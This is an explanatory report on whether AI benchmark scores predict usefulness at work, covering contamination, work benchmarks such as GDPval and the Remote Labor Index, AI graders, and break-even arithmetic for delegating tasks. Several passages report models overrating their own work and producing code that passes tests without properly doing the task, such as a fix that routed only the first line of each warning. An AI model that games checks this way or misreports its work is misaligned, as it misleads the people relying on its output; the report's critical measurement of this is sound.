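A model's release date explained about half of the variation in the single factor. A sample that runs from weak older models to the latest ones covers a far wider range than any buyer would consider, which is roughly the opposite problem to range restriction in hiring studies. Almost any two tests will correlate in such a sample if newer models do better on both. A firm choosing among three models released this autumn needs to know whether the test still predicts which of them will work better, so Zhu recommends comparing models from the same release window.

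### Predicting one benchmark from others

Zhu also hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where predicting the same average score for every model would give an error of about 1.

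Those figures come from ridge regression, a method that adds up weighted inputs. With two methods based on decision trees, which split the data through a series of yes-or-no questions, the factors instead increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they fit the data best, and trees often struggle with as few as 96 cases. That is reasonable, but he hadn't specified in his plan which method he would rely on, and the increases in error are several times larger than the reduction with ridge regression.

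The factors also helped slightly more with the eight other benchmarks than with the four economic ones, so the result isn't specific to work. When Zhu hid one economic test, the other three stayed among the predictors. He acknowledges that hiding all four at once would be a sharper check, but he did not run it, so his results don't show how well academic scores alone would predict scores on work-like tests.

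Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, used a test closer to a work sample. They had an AI write realistic chatbot requests from workers in 43 occupations. Ten models answered them, and an AI judge compared each answer with one from a reference model. Within each occupation, the researchers compared the models' scores with their GDPval scores and found an average rank correlation of 0.67. The occupation tests did as well as or better than general capability benchmarks in most comparisons, though not every difference was statistically significant.

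This fits the pattern in human hiring, where tests specific to the job predict performance better. Wan and colleagues also estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's. But ten models is a very small sample. For a single occupation, a correlation of 0.67 among ten models is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than it seems to, because the same ten models appear in all of them.

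All these studies are limited mainly because they predict one benchmark from others. None uses a firm's output, a worker's earnings or even a supervisor's rating. Wan and colleagues leave the link to employment, wages and productivity for future work, and Zhu says his tests are internal to the leaderboard. An AI counterpart to the hiring studies would have to give workers different models and measure what they produced. The 0.67 for AI is a correlation between two tests, so it is not comparable to the 0.31 correlation between people's test scores and their job performance.

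### How scores can overstate usefulness

The simplest problem is contamination, which means that test questions or close variants of them have ended up in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, separate this from ordinary measurement noise by writing a benchmark score *s* as

$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\varepsilon}{B}$$

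where *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* is systematic bias, *ε* is random error and *B* is how well the questions separate the current top models. As a benchmark saturates, *B* falls and the noise grows. Contamination lowers *B* too, but it also adds to *ξ*, and repeating the test does not average out a bias. The equation is a theoretical model, so it shows how a score can mislead without estimating by how much.

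Training to the test, which Epoch AI calls "benchmaxxing" in its extreme form, can inflate scores even if no test questions have leaked. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that because companies want good results at launch, the people who design training tasks take inspiration from the evaluations, perhaps without meaning to. If models also generalise poorly from what they practise, he said, their scores will overstate their usefulness. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and will probably have a worse career than a student who does well after 100 hours.

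Training on tasks that resemble a test is harmless if the skill transfers, and it's how most people prepare for a profession. Burnham thinks coding agents are useful on many tasks that don't obviously resemble the benchmarks, but he adds that companies may be training on far more kinds of task than outsiders can see.

Test makers' choice of subjects causes a different kind of error. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematics, coding and similar topics account for 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of American jobs. Answers in these subjects are easy to check automatically, and developers can use the same checks in training, so a model may improve fastest on the work that benchmarks cover most. An average over those benchmarks would then overstate its progress at, say, managing a hotel, even if every score were accurate and no question had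 leaked.

Many benchmark makers offer little evidence on whether their scores predict performance at work. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks. According to Zhu, they found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity and just 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. A test without a validity study can still be good, but forecasters have to guess what a five-point lead on it means.

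Two Epoch AI staff members disagree about how much of the problem lies with the tests. Tom Adamczewski says that if he had been told in 2020 that AI would be able to answer questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted much bigger economic effects than those that followed when models were scoring around 50%. He suspects that long, messy work is inherently hard to capture in a benchmark. Burnham replies that GPQA was only ever evidence that a model could answer self-contained science questions, and that people expected too much of it. He also thinks the enormous investment in AI and its growing revenue show that the benchmarks correctly signaled something important. Both can be correct, since Burnham is defending a narrow reading of the score, while most forecasts need the broader reading that Adamczewski describes.

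### When the ranking is right and the level is wrong

Scores may still be a good guide to which model is better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumed that the expected score depends on the difference:

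$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha (C - D)\big)$$

The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and *α* sets how steep it is for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the difficulties are on the same scale, the method can compare two models that never took the same test.

Ho and colleagues say that the resulting order broadly matches users' experience, though this is their impression, not a survey result. They also compared the scale with time horizons, which measure how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. The combined scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA alone and a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Some of this fit probably reflects newer models doing better on everything, and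 a time horizon is itself a test result. Still, it is evidence that combining many tests is better than relying on one.

A single ranking can be wrong for a particular buyer. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark, so a software company and a mapping company might reasonably choose different models.

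Contamination seems to distort model rankings less than score levels. In separate work, Zhu built a price index for AI services that uses benchmark scores to adjust for quality. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, so contamination mattered little for choosing a model. But it mattered for estimating how quickly AI was getting cheaper, because removing those benchmarks moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

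Correlations don't reveal this kind of error. If every model's score were 40 points too high, the order of the models and every correlation in these studies would be the same. The two models that lead Epoch AI's general index may well be the best available for the institute's own staff tasks, but neither met the standard it expects of an employee.

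## Benchmarks made from paid work

Work benchmarks test whether a model can do paid work by giving it tasks modelled on professional ones or taken directly from them. Their makers choose the work, how much to tell the model and who judges the result, and these choices greatly affect the score. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared three work benchmarks for Epoch AI in February, when the top scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

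### Where the tasks come from

To choose the occupations for GDPval, OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and selected the mostly digital occupations in each whose workers earn the most in total. It used a language model to label each occupation's tasks in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what workers do, as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. The final list has 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

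Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards and then prepare a quote from a spreadsheet of prices. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from finished freelance jobs. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. Each sample included the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. From 550 initial projects, and some from other sources, the researchers kept 240. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, but a few very large projects raise both averages, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200.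 One of the public examples, which took the freelancer 60 hours, asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It was developed by Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce data for AI developers. According to *APEX-Agents* (2026), professionals first carried out simulated projects, including the planning, research and finished deliverables. The files from these projects became 33 "worlds", and the professionals wrote 480 tasks for an agent to complete inside them. In one task, the agent must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a file system that also contains another client's documents and privacy laws from outside Europe. Mercor's experts estimate that a task takes an experienced professional one to two hours.

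| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) | 480 (all public) |
| Origin | Professionals wrote them | Freelancers had already done them | Professionals wrote them |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 1–2 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs | Short written answers |
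| Grader | Human experts | Human evaluators | An AI with a rubric |

Longer tasks aren't necessarily worth more. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average 29-hour freelance project. They also note that Mercor used language models to make its APEX-Agents tasks harder, so scores may be low partly because the tasks were selected for difficulty.

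### What counts as a success

For GDPval, an expert in the occupation reads the request and ranks the deliverables without being told who made them. Each comparison takes over an hour. Results are usually reported as the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. In February's top result, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% and tied 14%, so experts preferred the human's work 26% of the time. This doesn't mean that an employer would have accepted 74% of the model's work, because a grader can prefer the better of two poor reports.

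Two human experts grading the same work gave the same verdict only 71% of the time. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind, because models' outputs have recognisable traits. For example, Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The Remote Labor Index uses a stricter standard. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so evaluators now judge each deliverable as a whole and explain their verdict in writing.

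These evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but that isn't good evidence that they grade more reliably than GDPval's experts. At launch, nearly every deliverable failed. If two people each passed a random 2.5% of deliverables without looking at them, their verdicts would match about 95% of the time.

An automation rate counts a $50 job the same as a $10,000 one. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which the cost of the whole set would fall if clients used AI wherever it succeeded more cheaply:

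$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min(\text{cost}_{H},\ \text{cost}_{AI})}{\sum \text{cost}_{H}}$$

Here cost*_H_* is the freelancer's price and cost*_AI_* is the price of the cheapest successful AI attempt. If every AI fails, the client pays the freelancer's price. Suppose freelancers charge $100, $200 and $700 for three projects, and an AI completes only the first, for $10. The automation rate is 33%, but the total cost falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is only 9%. Even 9% is optimistic, because the formula omits the cost of failed attempts and of identifying them.

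APEX-Agents uses an AI to check each answer against a list of facts it should contain. The headline score is the share of tasks an agent passes on its first attempt. About 90% of the tasks ask for a text response, which suits this kind of grading better than an animated advertisement would.

### How the scores have moved

GDPval is the closest of the three to saturation. In OpenAI's original tests, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 the top score was 74%. OpenAI's launch materials for GPT-6 Astra did not include a new GDPval score.

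Mercor has published scores for newer models on both the public GDPval tasks and an extended, held-out version of the benchmark. Mercor's two sets of scores can be compared with each other, but they aren't a continuation of OpenAI's series.

| Model | Public tasks | Extended version | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 |
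| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 |

The five models lose between 13 and 27 points on the extended version, and Fable 5 moves from last place to first. If the extended version were simply harder, all five should lose roughly the same amount. One likely reason for the uneven losses is that developers trained some of these models on the public tasks or very similar ones. The new tasks may also suit some models better. Either way, a score of about 85% on the public tasks is weak evidence that a model would do as well on a similar assignment from a new client.

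Progress on APEX-Agents is harder to track. Gemini 3 Flash did best of the eight models in the original paper, passing 24.0% of the tasks. By February, Opus 4.6 had raised the top score to 30%.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have had the largest proportional rise. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects (Import AI, 2026). The next leader, Opus 4.6, reached 4.17%. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5.

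The Center's page now lists Fable 5's score as 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* earlier reported 16.1%, and Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* quotes the Center's own text with that number. Completing 39 projects would have made the score 16.3%, so 16.1% can't be a share of all 240. The earlier figure probably came from a run that left out some projects.

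The sample size matters more than the correction. If the 240 projects were a random draw from a much larger pool, 38 successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 12% to 21%. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by only five projects, which could be luck, but the rise from 6 successes at launch to 38 about eight months later is far too large to be.

An automation rate does not measure improvement in work that clients would still reject. For example, one client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those from earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center says a client would not have accepted the ring, or either of the other two Fable 5 deliverables it displays, as finished work. To track this kind of improvement, Mazeika and colleagues also have evaluators compare pairs of AI deliverables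 and calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

### Better models or better equipment

The agents that scored 2.5% had much less time and software than the ones the Center tested in July. Brand and Burnham report that the first set-ups gave an agent one hour per project and had little relevant software installed. By July, an agent had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs and, for projects that needed one, a powerful graphics processor. The Center ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the same scaffolds that programmers use, and added a tool for operating the desktop by taking screenshots, clicking and typing.

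The Center also added a second agent as a critic. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so the critic opens the files, checks them against the brief and sends the work back with objections. This repeats until the critic accepts the work or the money runs out. The Center says this improves the results but gives no figure for how much.

This makes it hard to say how much of the rise came from the models. Opus 4.6 scored 4.17% in an older scaffold, and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the new one. The Center didn't report a rerun of Opus 4.6 in the new scaffold, which would show how much of the difference came from the scaffold.

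Some evidence suggests that the models account for much of it. Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and more software than the first agents but still scored only about 4%, so those upgrades were not enough on their own. In July, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in the same scaffold, and Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects. Its budget was $150 per project and Opus 4.8's was $50, but the Center raised the limit because Fable 5 costs more per token (the unit of text that developers charge for). The Center set both limits so that few projects would reach them. If few did, most of the gap between the two models' results reflects a difference in ability.

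In a more controlled test on GDPval, OpenAI kept the model the same and changed its instructions. It told GPT-5 to check its work rigorously and to look at its documents as images before submitting them. The share of agents that inspected their output this way rose from 15% to 97%. Stray black squares, which had affected more than half of the PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. These few paragraphs of instructions raised the model's win rate by 5 percentage points, a useful gain but a small one compared with the 26-point rise between Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.2 Pro.

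Scaffolds may still be lowering scores. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop that the Remote Labor Index provides, so agents have to use free alternatives that professionals might not choose. In APEX-Agents, an agent has to manage 79 tools, many of which only repackage common Python libraries. Brand and Burnham suspect that models would do better in an ordinary coding scaffold that let them use the libraries directly.

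### When an AI does the grading

Human grading is slow and expensive, and its cost rises as the deliverables improve. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an automated judge, an agent that opens the AI's files and the freelancer's in the proper applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness until its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' combined rate of 3.3%. It then used the same settings on two models that had not been used in the adjustment.

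| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold and Opus 4.8's more than twofold, but its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. A developer could use the judge to check whether a new model is better than the last, but not to estimate how many projects the model can do.

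The Center for AI Safety thinks the AI judge fails because agents still aren't good at operating professional software, which is also why the AI workers fail. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry.

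The critic may have made the judge's grades less reliable. In the July set-up, workers revised their files until the critic, another AI, found no more problems, and then the judge graded them. If AI reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, this process would remove the flaws the judge could detect and leave the ones it couldn't. The Center could test this by grading the same models' work with and without the critic.

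OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agrees with human experts 66% of the time, only 5 points below the rate at which they agree with each other. But OpenAI measured that on models from 2025, and it may not hold for newer ones. The Remote Labor Index judge also matched humans well until the models changed. OpenAI doesn't consider its grader a full substitute for experts. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI judge compares models only with each other, so the scores can be used to rank models but not to compare them with professionals.

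### Longer projects are not harder for AI

A time horizon, the human length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, is a useful measure only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. A common way to express this is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a - b \ln t)$$

where *t* is the number of hours a person needs, *σ* is again an S-shaped curve, and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when *t* = *e*^(*a*/*b*), which is its time horizon.

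The Center grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken the freelancers and found that each AI model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. It concluded that the time-horizon model fits these data poorly, and it still reports the automation rate as its main measure.

A nearly flat line makes the time horizon meaningless. Suppose a model completes 15.8% of one-hour projects, which makes *a* about −1.67. If *b* is 0.1, its success rate falls to 11% for 100-hour projects, and the formula gives a time horizon of 0.2 milliseconds. If *b* is −0.1, the success rate rises to 23%, and the formula reaches 50% only at about 18 million hours. The two lines differ by a few percentage points over most of the range that the projects cover.

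Freelance projects probably show no clear link between length and difficulty for AI because they differ in so many other ways. Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a skilled person, but current models can't do either reliably. They can finish in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours. Length may still predict difficulty within one kind of work, and the Center accepts that it does for coding. Mixing many kinds of work can hide that relationship, especially if the long projects are of kinds that AI does well.

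The slope itself is uncertain, because freelancers reported their own hours and even Fable 5 had only 38 successes across the whole range of task lengths. Still, a forecaster can't take a time horizon from software tasks, such as those behind the evaluator METR's well-known trend, and assume that a model can do any remote job of the same length.

### Testing AI on one employer's work

Epoch AI's Automation Reports test models on its own staff's work. The series began in February 2026, when Anson Ho, a senior researcher, tried to automate parts of his job. One task in *How close is AI to taking my job?* was to copy an article from Google Docs to the institute's website and newsletter. OpenAI's browser agent copied some of the article but made a mess of the footnotes. Ho counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the result, and none of his tasks passed. He gave AI a 10% chance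 of doing the whole copying task, even slowly, by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

The October version had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and designing research projects. Each of the six models got roughly the same background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each had one attempt at each task and no human help. This setup is messier than a prompt with all the necessary files attached, because the model has to work out which information it needs.

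The two leading models met 65% of Epoch AI's rubric on average, but Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't put them 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier items. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even after receiving many examples of the institute's graphic style, whereas a staff designer made a simple one. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks. The newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short of the employee standard.

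These reports are closer to a normal job than the three larger benchmarks are, but they are a small sample from an unusual employer, since most offices don't research AI data centers. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, a small difference between two models could easily be chance, so the finding that every model fell short is more reliable than their ranking.

Scores also depend heavily on the pass mark. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on tax work in which they must go through a client's records and notice problems the client may have missed. An attempt passes only if it earns 95% of the rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts, followed by Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 4.8%. The work is different from Epoch AI's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a strict pass mark lowers scores on any work with many requirements. A client who needs the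 whole tax return to be right will care more about the chance that a model meets every criterion than about its chance of meeting each one. If a return has to satisfy 20 criteria and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each, it will meet all 20 only 36% of the time.

### How much work these benchmarks cover

The three larger work benchmarks are much broader than the usual tests of mathematics and coding, but each still covers only part of the work people do on computers.

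GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations for which OpenAI had wage data, so it leaves out about 95% of them. An occupation can qualify even if up to 40% of its weighted tasks aren't digital, and GDPval doesn't test those tasks. In another version of the GDPval paper, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues add "digital knowledge-work" to their description of the tasks, which is more accurate than calling them economically valuable tasks in general.

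The Remote Labor Index started from Upwork's 64 categories of work. It removed those that involved physical labour, such as local photography, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excluded projects that required interaction with people or produced work that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web viewer. The final set covers 23 categories, with a lot of visual and audio work.

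These exclusions bias the score in different directions. Projects that need conversations with a client would probably be hard for current agents, but the benchmark also excludes back-end software development, which is one of the things models do best. So 15.8% isn't an estimate of how much remote work AI can do, and the true share could be higher or lower.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against aiming for broad coverage. They object to choosing work by its share of GDP or from the O\*NET list, because AI's impact is very uneven and many tasks don't justify the price of a top model. Their own benchmark for the research firm SemiAnalysis has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to compare the most expensive models for the customers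 most likely to buy them, but it is less useful for estimating how much of the economy AI could automate, because the makers chose the fields where they already expect AI to matter most.

The larger benchmarks are also tidier than most jobs. Brand and Burnham's main criticism is that every task is one-shot, meaning the agent reads a fixed prompt, works alone and submits its files. An employee would normally ask what the client wants, show someone a draft and revise it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also provide all the necessary information, and only that, at the start. This is fairly realistic for freelancers, who often work from a brief, but much less so for an account manager with years of emails and several unfinished projects. Models did worse on GDPval tasks when OpenAI gave them less context.

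APEX-Agents adds duplicate files and half-finished work for other clients, so an agent has to find the relevant documents, but it still doesn't have to consider company policy or a manager's plans for next year. Also, about 5% of GDPval tasks call for work as of a date that has now passed, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which makes them easier for a model that can look up what happened.

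Brand and Burnham expect models to become more useful as their scores on these benchmarks rise, but mostly for separate tasks that people delegate to them. They think that even if models got full marks on all three, people would still plan the work, divide it up and check the results, much as programmers now do with coding agents.

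## From a passed task to a productive worker

An employer gains from AI only if it saves more time than people spend planning, dividing up and checking the work. On most benchmarks, the test maker has already chosen the task, gathered the files, written down what a good answer needs and arranged the grading. An employee who hands a task to an AI has to do some version of all this.

### The work around the task

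Suppose a sales manager wants an AI to prepare a renewal quote for a client. The prices are in a spreadsheet, but the discount promised last spring is in an email, and the reason for it came up in a phone call. The manager can collect all of this for the AI, which may take longer than writing the quote, or give the AI access to the files and hope it looks in the right places.

Unstated requirements are harder to deal with, because the manager may not think to mention them. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists some common ones in software: a programmer should reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and write tests that would catch a real bug. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, says models still struggle to infer what users want, so people have to step in.

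An employee who is told once to send a client's quotes in euros will probably remember the correction. A model won't, so someone has to put it in a file that the scaffold loads each time. This works well for a simple rule, but probably less well for an editor's taste, which a junior colleague learns over months of marked-up drafts.

Somebody also has to check the result. A glance may be enough for a chart, but checking a legal memo can mean reading every case it cites. Esposito and Zhang cite statements by the heads of several technology companies to argue that evaluation now limits the use of AI more than capability does. Some of their evidence comes from micro1, a platform for this kind of expert labour, which would benefit if companies accepted the argument. But they have a point that expert reviewers are scarce, and a firm whose AI produces ten times as many memos can't simply hire ten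 times as many reviewers.

The manager is still responsible if the quote is wrong. The client will complain to the manager, who can't discipline the AI or expect it to be more careful next time. So a sensible manager will check an AI's quote more closely than a trusted colleague's, at least until the AI has a long record of accurate quotes.

### When it pays to try the AI first

Suppose a person needs *h* hours to do a task. An AI attempt costs *c*, which includes writing the instructions and paying for the computing, both converted into hours of the person's time. Checking the result takes *v* hours, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the person throws the attempt away and starts from scratch. On average, trying the AI first costs

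$$c + v + (1-p)h$$

This is less than *h*, the cost of doing the task by hand, when

$$p > \frac{c+v}{h}$$

The average GDPval task takes a professional seven hours. If *c* is close to zero and checking takes one hour, trying the AI first saves time when it succeeds on more than about 14% of tasks. If checking takes three hours, it has to succeed on more than 43%. A model with a 30% success rate would therefore save 1.1 hours per task with one-hour checks and waste 0.9 hours with three-hour checks.

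The time spent checking therefore matters as much as the benchmark score. Programmers may have taken up agents early partly because automated tests can find many mistakes in code within minutes.

The cost of an attempt isn't always close to zero, either. The Center for AI Safety budgeted up to $150 per project for Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index, where the median project had cost $200 with a freelancer.

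The formula underestimates the AI's usefulness when a failed attempt is still a useful draft. Suppose checking an attempt takes the person one hour and repairing a bad one takes three. Even if the AI never produces finished work, the person spends four hours on the task instead of seven. The models that fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard in Hong's tests could therefore still have saved the staff time.

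It is too optimistic when errors get past the check. Suppose the reviewer misses a share *m* of the failures, and each one costs *L* hours to put right later. Trying the AI first then pays when

$$p > 1 - \frac{h-c-v}{(1-m)h + mL}$$

The table gives the success rate the AI needs on a seven-hour task, using invented figures for a quick check and a thorough one.

| Cost of a missed error | One-hour check that misses 10% of failures | Three-hour check that misses 2% |
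| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 hours | 14% | 43% |
| 70 hours | 55% | 52% |
| 700 hours | 92% | 81% |

When a missed error costs no more than redoing the task, the thresholds are the same as before. When it costs 100 times as much, as a mistake in a contract might, the AI must succeed about four times in five to be worth trying, even with the thorough check. These thresholds are a little too high because they assume that the person never makes mistakes. If people also make costly errors on the task, a less reliable AI can still be worth trying.

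### Reliability over many steps

The same success rate per step can produce very different values of *p* depending on how long the job is. The arithmetic is the same as for the tax return with 20 criteria. If one uncorrected slip ruins a 20-step job, an agent that is 95% reliable on each step finishes 36% of its jobs correctly, and one that is 99% reliable finishes 82%:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36 \qquad 0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

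On the seven-hour task, an agent that succeeds 36% of the time is worth using if checking its work takes one hour, but not if checking takes three. An 82% success rate is high enough in both cases. To finish nine in ten of these jobs, an agent would need to be about 99.5% reliable at each step. At 99% per step, it would finish only 37% of jobs that take 100 steps.

Raising an agent's score on a nearly solved benchmark from 95% to 99% could more than double the number of jobs it completes if the benchmark measures a step that each job repeats many times. The increase may make no difference if the job rarely needs what the benchmark measures.

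The calculation assumes that slips are independent and that nobody fixes them. An agent that slips on 5% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five slips has an effective reliability of 99% per step. Errors also tend to cluster, because an agent that misreads the request may get everything after that wrong. If errors simply compounded, success would fall as projects got longer. The Remote Labor Index didn't find this, although its long and short projects involve different kinds of work.

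### When maintainers reject code that passes its tests

The *p* in these formulas is the chance that the employer would accept the work, which can be much lower than a benchmark score. Some of the best evidence comes from open-source software, where volunteers and companies propose changes to a project's code and its maintainers decide whether to merge them into the official version.

SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problems from open-source projects and runs automated tests on its fixes. In March, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which fixes were written by AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste or mood.

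After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't properly fix the original problem. A model that scores 60% on such a benchmark might therefore have a *p* of about 30%. Delegating a seven-hour task that takes three hours to check would save time on average at 60%, but lose time at 30%.

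The maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which favored the AI in the comparison. But each model was also at a disadvantage because it had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and submit a better version. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

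Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to validate one specific change, so they may reject a sound solution that works differently. METR found this in only one problem in a small sample of 27, so the errors in that sample mostly favoured the AI.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes Cognition's attempt to build the maintainers' standards into a benchmark. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, partly to write down what would stop them from merging a solution. A solution that fails any of these blocking criteria scores zero. Otherwise it earns points from a rubric that also covers qualities such as readability. If the agent writes tests, Cognition runs them on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes wouldn't have caught the bug.

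One task is to write a function that handles every warning a program prints. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there, and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer made sending every line through the function a blocking criterion.

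FrontierCode 2.0 requires larger changes and puts more weight on thoroughness. If a user reports a bug that also exists in closely related code, the agent should fix it in both places. Claude Opus 5.5 led Cognition's October results with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Anthropic has since reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The share of solutions a maintainer would merge could be higher than these scores, because a solution that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points for style. The maintainers also don't read each submission, so the result depends on how well their written criteria and the automated graders reflect their judgment.

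FrontierCode 2.0 separates some models that scored similarly on version 1.1. Opus 5.5's lead over Grok 4.7, for example, grew from 7 points to 17. A firm choosing between them might find they need quite different amounts of supervision.

### A trial with more than 500 professionals

Benchmarks can't show how much faster a person works with AI, because no person takes part in them. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured this with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Most came from the online research platform Prolific, after a screening that rejected about 90% of applicants. The study randomly assigned each participant one of 13 language models or no AI.

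The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analysing an experiment and making presentation slides. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it at least 5 out of 7. This gave them a reason to work quickly and well.

People with AI had base earnings per minute 81% higher than the control group's, and their average grade was 3.9 instead of 3.3. With bonuses included, their earnings per minute rose by $1.06, or 146%. The trial set its own pay rates, so the dollar figures don't measure what an employer would have gained.

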